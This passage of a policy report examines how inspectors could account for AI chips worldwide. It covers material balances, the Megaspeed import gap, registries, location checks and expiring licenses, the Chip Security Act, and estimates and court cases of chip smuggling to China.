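- Epoch AI assumes that the largest buyers pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip, which raises their estimated chip counts by about 3 to 6 percent. The difference between 3 and 6 percent is 30,000 H100-equivalents for every million.
- Vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server maker. Final delivery and installation can take weeks or months longer.
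- The total leaves out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.
- The total is cumulative sales, so it includes chips that have since failed. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year from the US supercomputing center mentioned earlier, a stock of 20.2 million would lose about 91,000 a year.

Better disclosure by owners reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The cloud company CoreWeave has published its number of GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's accelerators) and the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI could therefore estimate CoreWeave's stock without relying on Nvidia's customer shares, and it checked the result against CoreWeave's revenue. Even so, the 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents, a range of 55,000. About 71,000 of the central estimate of 852,000 were not yet in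 operation, and an inspector who counted only running machines would have recorded them as missing.

A 1 percent error in the world total is 202,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed Shavit assumed, a cluster of that size could complete his projected run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in about a week. To reveal a missing cluster of 1,000 H100s on its own, the world total would have to be accurate to about 0.005 percent, whereas a count of a single operator's 100,000 chips would have to be accurate to only 1 percent.

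Koopmanschap and Barten use the million unaccounted-for chips as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a useful order of magnitude, but it is an upper bound only if known owners declare every chip they bought. A traced owner could leave some of its purchases off its declaration, and those chips would still count as traced. The bound may also be too high, because many small owners probably hold some of the unaccounted-for chips. Others were presumably smuggled, and Epoch AI estimates about 300,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents for China alone.

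### The discrepancy at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean officials visited in 2025, shows what a balance for one owner can reveal. It rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to customers including the Chinese company Alibaba. US rules permitted such rentals outside China at the time.

Megaspeed started up in 2023, so its opening stock was probably close to zero. As Crypto News Navigator recounts from a Bloomberg investigation of December 2025, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, by November of that year. The count on the other side is much less certain. Epoch AI summarizes Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. If a full count came to 86,000, for illustration, the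 balance would look like this:

| Entry | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | 0 |
| Imports through November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Transfers and retirements | unknown, taken as 0 |
| Expected stock | at least 136,000 |
| Stock found (illustrative) | 86,000 |
| Unaccounted for | at least 50,000 |

A gap of this size would be 50 times the hidden cluster in the earlier example. A narrower comparison, limited to GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, does not depend on the illustrative count. More than half of the imported GPUs, or over 68,000, were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them when they visited Megaspeed's data centers.

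Such a gap can have innocent explanations. Chips may be in storage until a data center has enough power, or in a building that the visitors did not see. Thairath Online notes that Megaspeed operates in Indonesia as well as Malaysia, so a count in Malaysia alone would be incomplete. If the company moved chips from one country to the other, customs data could include them twice. It may also have returned or lawfully resold some, and customs entries can contain mistakes. Storage is a weaker explanation for the Blackwell chips, because most had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. For each of these explanations, there should be documents that an inspector could ask to see, such as warehouse receipts, export declarations or invoices.

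Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A full census could supply the missing entry in the balance. Because Megaspeed itself hired the firm, the census would be convincing only if it identified chips by serial number and let investigators compare them with Nvidia's and the server makers' records.

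Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found records of further imports after that date. Both could be true if Megaspeed bought chips through intermediaries. Nvidia's direct sales would then understate what Megaspeed received, and counting the missing chips would also require the intermediaries' records.

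Official findings so far don't show where the chips are. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology. The department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. On November 24, Singapore's prime minister said that Singapore and the US were still investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

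### When the record keepers are not independent

When the balance closes, the records agree with each other and with the count. This is strong evidence of a complete inventory only if the people who keep the records would not collude to falsify them. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the seller helps the operator hide 1,000 chips by recording 29,000 deliveries instead of 30,000. The expected stock falls to 100,000, which matches what the inspectors find. They would notice the missing chips only if they also checked the packaging plant's records and found that it had shipped 1,000 more chips than the seller could account for.

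Each extra record holder helps only if it is honest and well informed. US prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker that holds one of the middle records, with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Honest companies can also keep false records if a buyer deceives them. The Wire China describes a buyer who agreed to purchase more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million and, according to Lenovo, falsified his identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme, but its books would have shown a real sale to the wrong customer.

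The evidence on Megaspeed is stronger in this respect because the import figures come from customs offices in Malaysia and Indonesia, which neither bought nor sold the chips. An operator and a seller who agreed on a false number would also have had to smuggle the shipments past customs or misdeclare them.

A government under inspection may influence several record holders at once. For example, by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications, and Epoch AI knows of no significant sales of Huawei's AI chips abroad. If the fabs, the designer, the customers and the customs office are all in the same state, its government could in principle make their records agree. The problem is milder in the United States. Google designs its own accelerators and owns nearly all of them, so there is usually no sale to an outside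 buyer to check, although Broadcom, the American company that supplies the chips, also keeps records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

Inspectors would have to control the instruments and exit monitoring that Baker described at factories inside an inspected state, because figures from the factories' own staff would not be independent. Inspectors could also ask foreign suppliers how many lithography machines and memory stacks they had delivered. Those deliveries limit how many chips the state's factories could have made, provided that inspectors also account for earlier stockpiles. The limit becomes less useful as the state learns to make its own machines and memory.

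## Would a registry of chips make the inventory complete?

A registry is a permanent database with an entry for every accelerator, from the day it leaves the packaging plant until someone destroys it. A material balance shows inspectors how many chips are missing, and a registry would also show which ones they are and who last held each one. Inspectors could draw their samples from the registry instead of the operator's list, and the operator could not leave out a chip that the factory had already entered.

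### How a registry would work

The packaging plant would give each finished accelerator a unique identifier and enter it in the registry. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a stronger design would also store a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. An inspector could then send the chip a random number and check the signature it returns, which only a chip with that key can produce.

The seller and the buyer of a chip both report the transfer. If only one of them does, the entry stays open and the seller remains responsible. Holders also report when they move a chip to another site or retire it, and they have to show that they destroyed any chip they retired. Inspectors check this chain of custody by picking entries at random, asking the holder to produce the chip, and comparing each earlier transfer with invoices and shipping papers.

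Even honest companies would lose track of some chips. Suppose each chip changes hands five times, and in one transfer out of a thousand the parties make an error that nobody corrects. Companies would then lose track of about 0.5 percent of chips, or 500 in a fleet of 100,000. An inspector looking for 1,000 hidden chips would have to tell them apart from those 500. The registry makes this easier than a total alone would, because every lost chip has a last recorded holder whom the inspector can question.

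Shavit's directory of chip owners was already a registry of this kind. Also in 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry with random inspections for exported chips, to stop smuggling to China. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues extended the idea to an international registry, one of four ways they listed for governments to see who is developing advanced AI. They did not all agree on which of the four were desirable. The completeness requirement in Baker and colleagues' 2025 framework set a standard for such a registry to meet.

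The broadest proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. This is harder than enforcing export controls, which mainly requires knowing whether a chip has crossed the wrong border. Treaty inspectors would also have to account for chips that never left the country where they were sold.

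### Chips sold before the registry began

A registry started today would not include the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies have already sold, so someone would have to take a census of them. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law enforcement agencies do this through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting by owners, open-source research, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

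The natural place to start is the makers' records, which can supply serial numbers, models, sale dates and first buyers. Investigators would then compare these with what owners report. Suppose a maker's records list one million chips and owners report 950,000:

| | In the maker's records | Not in the maker's records |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by an owner | 940,000 | 10,000 |
| Not reported by any owner | 60,000 | unknown |

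The census is mainly useful for identifying the 60,000 chips that no owner reported. Some will be scrap, some will be in warehouses, and others will have been resold or smuggled. Investigators have each chip's serial number and first buyer, so they can trace it from there. If they resolve five sixths of the cases, 10,000 chips remain unexplained, enough for ten clusters of the size in the earlier example. A separate 10,000 chips, in the top right cell, could be typing errors, counterfeits or production that the maker did not record.

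Chips in the bottom right cell appear on neither list. Statisticians who check a census against a second survey have the same empty cell, and they estimate it by assuming that absence from one list is independent of absence from the other. The estimate here would be 60,000 × 10,000 / 940,000, or about 640 chips. But the assumption fails for a hidden cluster, because a buyer who obtained chips off the books would also avoid reporting them. The true number could therefore be far higher.

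Resales would also complicate a census, since a chip may have had several owners after the maker's first customer. The census would also need makers to share their records. If Huawei or the Chinese government refused, inspectors would have no serial numbers for most of the accelerators made in China.

A deadline after which it is illegal to hold an unregistered chip would give honest owners a reason to register their chips. It would also help inspectors, because finding an unregistered cluster would prove a violation even if they could not tell what the chips had computed.

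Most chips that the census misses will keep working for years. If a million chips escaped it and failed at the 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, about 978,000 would still work five years later. Chips that run hard may fail faster, and old ones use more electricity for the same work, but they do not become harmless, because a training run of a given size takes the same number of operations on old hardware as on new. Scher and colleagues point out that as algorithms and data improve, a run of that size also produces a more capable model.

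A registry can include nearly all new chips, provided that inspectors also monitor the factories. It would still miss some older chips. Their number would not grow, but it would hardly shrink either, and inspectors would have to look for them in other ways.

### Who has to register

Registering every accelerator would include universities, small companies and hobbyists with too few chips for a large training run. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance, as one of several safeguards for privacy and other interests. This exclusion would need a threshold for how small a holding has to be.

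Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, and about seven of Google's newer TPUv7 accelerators are enough to reach the limit.

The limit has to fit the training runs that the agreement restricts. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². At the speed Shavit assumed, 16 H100s would pass the lower threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the higher one. A US export rule discussed below sets a much higher limit, equal to roughly 760 H100s, for a different purpose. The table compares the limits of 16 and 760 H100s with one in between.

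| Largest exempt site | Time for one site to perform 10²⁴ operations | Exempt sites needed for 10²⁵ operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 20 |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 4 |
| 760 H100s | 15 days | 1 |

Real runs would take longer, but a limit of several hundred chips would still be useless for enforcing the ban in the MIRI draft. With a limit of 16, a single exempt site would be a minor concern, but one owner could have many such sites, so the rule would need to count chips under common control together.

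A low threshold also means dealing with many more owners, though public data do not show how many more. Registering every chip at the factory and varying only what its holder must do afterward could ease the trade-off. A university with one server might confirm once a year that it still has the server, while a large data center would report every move. If small holdings were exempt from the registry, 63 sales of 16 chips each could add up to a cluster of 1,000 chips without any of them being registered.

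### Chips that report their location

Everything described so far depends on people filing reports, but location verification gets some of the information from the chip itself. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is no more than about 200 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer, because that would require a faster signal.

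Nvidia already has a tool that works partly this way. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The tool combines response times with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a small part of the world's stock, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

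Voltgrid News also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that this kind of check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore, because the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. The check also can't show whether a chip is in a declared hall or in an unlisted building across the street.

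If a registered chip that normally responds every day stops responding, inspectors can ask its owner to produce it long before a random sample would have selected it. But repairs and power cuts also take chips offline. If 2 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips were offline on an ordinary day, that would be 2,000 chips, twice the number in the hidden cluster, so only a long silence would justify a visit. Inspectors would get no such warning from an unregistered chip, because they don't expect it to respond.

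### Licenses that expire

An expiring license would deal with that case. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid license, a digitally signed file that lasts for a fixed period. Owners could renew licenses only for registered chips that were where they should be. A chip outside the system would stop working when its license ran out, so inspectors would not have to find it to prevent its use.

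The length of the license determines how much computation a diverted cluster could perform. With 30-day licenses, 1,000 H100s that disappeared just after a renewal could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations before they stopped, compared with 3 × 10²⁵ in a full year. The 30-day total would still exceed the MIRI draft's ban. To keep the cluster below 10²⁴ operations, licenses would have to last less than 12 days. For 10,000 chips, they could last only a little over one day. Shorter licenses also increase the risk that a network failure or an administrative mistake shuts down an honest data center.

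License expiry works only on chips designed or updated to require a license. Owners of hidden chips have no reason to install an update, so older hidden chips stay outside the system. Scher and colleagues expect that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip still need development, and would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

An owner with unlimited access to a chip may also be able to disable the license check. Shavit relied on inspectors to see the damage from tampering, but they never examine an undeclared chip. Disabling the check on 1,000 chips is slow and expensive if each one has to be opened in a laboratory, but if a firmware flaw allows one program to unlock every chip of the same model, expiry adds little protection against a capable state.

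### Security objections

Nvidia argued in 2025 that a kill switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This objection is much stronger against licenses than against location checks. A server can check location by measuring the chip's response times, without the power to turn the chip off or access to the owner's data. Designers can reduce the danger from licenses by making a chip stop only when its license lapses. An attacker would then have no shutdown command to steal, but could still stop the chip more slowly by blocking renewals.

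A harder problem for an international agreement is who would issue the licenses. If every license needs signatures from both the United States and China, either government can shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each government can license its own secret cluster. A possible compromise is to let either government issue licenses but have chips accept only licenses that appear in a log both sides can read. A government could still run unregistered chips, but the other side would see more licenses than declared chips. This would again depend on owners being unable to break their chips' security.

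The registry would itself be a security risk, because it would show where a country's most important computers are. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing computing power. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by letting the host government keep the exact locations and disclose them only for the chips in a sample. The host would have to commit to the full list before the sample is drawn, for example by depositing a hash of it. Otherwise, it could change the entries after learning which chips the inspectors had selected.

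In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, replied that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Nvidia's decision to make its own tool mandatory for some customers is better evidence. It shows that location checks can work with customers who cooperate, but not that they can withstand an owner who tampers with the chips.

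### US law in December 2026

No US law yet requires owners to register AI chips or exporters to equip them with location tracking. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, would come closest. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

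Lawmakers have loosened the requirement. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required exported chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification." A June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) would require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose this requirement. According to Newsroom America, the act as drafted would allow the mechanism to be a location signal, an inspection of the facility or a statement by the company.

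Of these options, a location signal or an inspection would give the government its own evidence, whereas a company statement is another declaration by the party under scrutiny. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, and that unless visits are random or at very short notice, an owner can move chips before the auditors arrive. The requirement also applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so the act would be of little help to a foreign inspector who wanted to check an American inventory.

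The bill now depends on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress reliably passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is one of three such bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text.

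The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted through export licensing. On November 16 it filed the rule mentioned earlier on data centers with Chinese customers. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. The licenses and reports will give officials a record of many new chips in these countries, including some resales.

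The controls on data centers with Chinese customers cover some of the chips that were installed before the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, they apply above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers are counted together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one system among several buildings. Data centers that provided this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." In effect, this is a small compulsory census of existing clusters with Chinese customers. Other chips that were already in the five countries need a license only if someone moves them on or transfers them.

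## What do smuggling cases reveal about chips missing from the records?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still brought in large numbers. In the largest known cases, the makers' sales records included the chips but named a buyer who allegedly passed them on. Smuggling is therefore the best available evidence of how many chips go missing from commercial records when someone is trying to evade those records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

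The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, six times the share that would be lost to honest mistakes in the registry example. It is also roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power for AI. The estimate excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent.

### Counting from both ends

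A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the total separately from each end and combined the results.

The estimate from the supply side begins with 12 cases of alleged smuggling in 2024 and 2025, taken from court documents and press reports. The alleged quantities add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

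total smuggled = alleged quantity × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists have discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, a number chosen here because it gives a total close to Epoch AI's median for this method.

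| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | about 217,000 |
| 80% | about 163,000 |

Epoch AI's supply-side estimate is 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

Epoch AI based its estimate of the detection rate on an analogy with tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, at 33 percent. It expected chip smuggling to be detected more often than other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but no one can test it because undetected smuggling leaves no cases to count. Nuclear analysts had the same difficulty estimating the chance of finding undeclared facilities.

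An inspector also can't use the 25 percent as a value for g, the chance of finding a hidden cluster. Someone who learns that 1,000 chips went to China last year has detected the smuggling but still doesn't know which building the chips are in.

Two of the cases, involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. One more undiscovered scheme on the scale of the Supermicro case would raise the alleged total by half, so the true detection rate depends heavily on whether a few large operations are still unknown.

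The estimate from the buyers' side multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. According to Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one described an order for 2,000. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that dealers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves.

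With middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, dealers would sell 120,000 chips a year, and the total would be about 146,000. Epoch AI's published figure for 2024, which also accounts for the supply-side cases, is 169,000. For the full period through 2025, the dealer method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated totals, giving more weight to the supply-side set. Averaging narrowed the interval because a high draw from one method was often averaged with a lower draw from the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, but both methods rely partly on the same news reports and include some of the same chips. Both would also miss a large buyer that arranged its own imports and attracted no attention, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

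### Earlier estimates

Two groups had made similar estimates before. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of around 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. Its model combines small purchases through shell companies with large ones by real cloud companies that act as fronts and send part of what they buy to China. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compared these results with its own, and the table gives them with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

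| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

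The gap is wider in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, from the newer Blackwell generation.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks because two of the estimates draw on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 assumptions about dealers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and counted 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable."

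### The Supermicro case

Half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations comes from a single prosecution. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use.

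The intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that most of them went on to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million worth, for a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the servers, by value, reached China.

As the intermediary's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. In August 2025 they counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the count covered nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the machines on display were non-working substitutes and that the real ones were already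 in China. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same substitutes for a Commerce Department inspection in December.

If the allegation is true, the number of servers on the floor matched the paperwork while the working chips were in another country. Counting shows only that the right number of correctly labeled objects is present. A non-working substitute would fail both the log check in Shavit's design and the cryptographic challenge in the registry design. If all 2,107 servers were substitutes, testing any one of them would have revealed the problem. If only a tenth were, testing 29 at random would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

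The choice of auditor matters as well. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for a sympathetic one, and EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. The compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, but their audit did not establish whether their suspicions were right. A lawyer outside the company told Fortune (2026) that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme, which is only partly fair given that the staff stopped shipments.

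None of this has gone to trial. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea covers four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026). His agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim of the deception. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt or show how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

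### The Taiwanese indictment and other cases

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, though Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. Of 130 servers, 74 allegedly reached China and the other 56 never left Taiwan. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong.

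At eight chips per server, 74 servers hold 592 chips, more than half the number in the hidden cluster of the earlier example. The authorities stopped 43 percent of the servers in this case, but that figure is weak evidence about smuggling in general, because a scheme that succeeds completely may never come to court.

The prosecutors say Nvidia's sales process required on-site checks of customers that bought more than eight high-end servers. But they also allege that an Nvidia manager who authorized the release of the chips took part in the scheme. Two former Supermicro employees are among the accused. If the charges are true, the approval records that an inspector would want as independent evidence came partly from people inside the scheme.

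Other American cases are smaller. In Houston, a company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and two other businessmen face charges. Authorities there seized more than $50 million worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China in this case comes from a plea agreement, so it has a firmer basis than most of the others on its list. Clough (2026) reports in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* that a Chinese national pleaded guilty in Los Angeles in January to exporting AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars."

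Some cases were only allegations when prosecutors announced them. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges against four people in a Florida case in which the listed buyer was a real estate company. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes charges against three men who allegedly tried to buy chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand.

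### How the cases came to light

| Case | Legal position | What helped to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large | Company staff questioned the growing orders |
| B300 servers in Taiwan | Charges | Supermicro cooperated with the authorities |
| Houston network | Guilty pleas by a company and its owner, charges against two others | Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment |
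| Megaspeed | Under investigation, denies wrongdoing | Import records exceeded the chips found on site |
| Order for 2,400 H100s | Press report | A broker spoke to a journalist |

In the two largest cases, records raised suspicion when someone compared them with information from outside the seller's books. In the Megaspeed case, that information was customs data. In the Supermicro case, it was the intermediary's capacity. Prosecutors allege that the intermediary could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying, and that the defendants produced false leases to suggest it could. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what started the criminal investigation, so the company's doubts may not have been the first lead.

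Checking documents alone worked less well. In the Los Angeles case, shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with paperwork that appeared valid, and exports to those countries did not require a license at the time. A border official who checked only the forms would have had no reason to stop them.

Physical checks have a mixed record. Covering Katy, a Texas news site, reports that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025 as part of the Houston case. The order for 2,400 H100s, worth about $120 million, was large enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted. That visit and the count at Supermicro's customer suggest that a single announced visit is weak evidence that chips will stay in place.

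Insiders have been a valuable source of information about smuggling. Supermicro attributes the arrests of two of its former employees in Taiwan to its own cooperation, and dealers in China have told reporters what they sell. CNAS wants Congress to pay rewards for such information, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial fraud. CNAS estimates that the commission's program helped it collect at least $7 billion in penalties between 2011 and 2024. A large smuggling scheme needs many participants, including buyers, brokers and shippers, and any of them could come forward.

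Discovery has also been slow. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around 2024, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026. Epoch AI notes that the indictment came long after the Commerce Department held shipments to the intermediary. A late discovery can still help export enforcement by leading to convictions and stopping further shipments, but a training run that breaks a rule may be over by then, since the run in the earlier example takes only a year.

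### Smugglers and governments

Smuggling chips past US export controls is different from a government hiding them from treaty inspectors. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are missing from US records, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are. Selling restricted chips is legal within China. If China joined a treaty, it could declare these chips, and inspectors could sample them like any others. Owners might hesitate to report them if US prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the smugglers, so the treaty might have to prohibit that use.

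Many of the chips may also be in groups too small to matter. A dealer who sells a few dozen at a time supplies universities and small companies as well as large AI developers, and there are no good public data on how many smuggled chips are under common control. But the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is enough for 290 clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to treat undeclared smuggled chips as a possible supply for hidden clusters.

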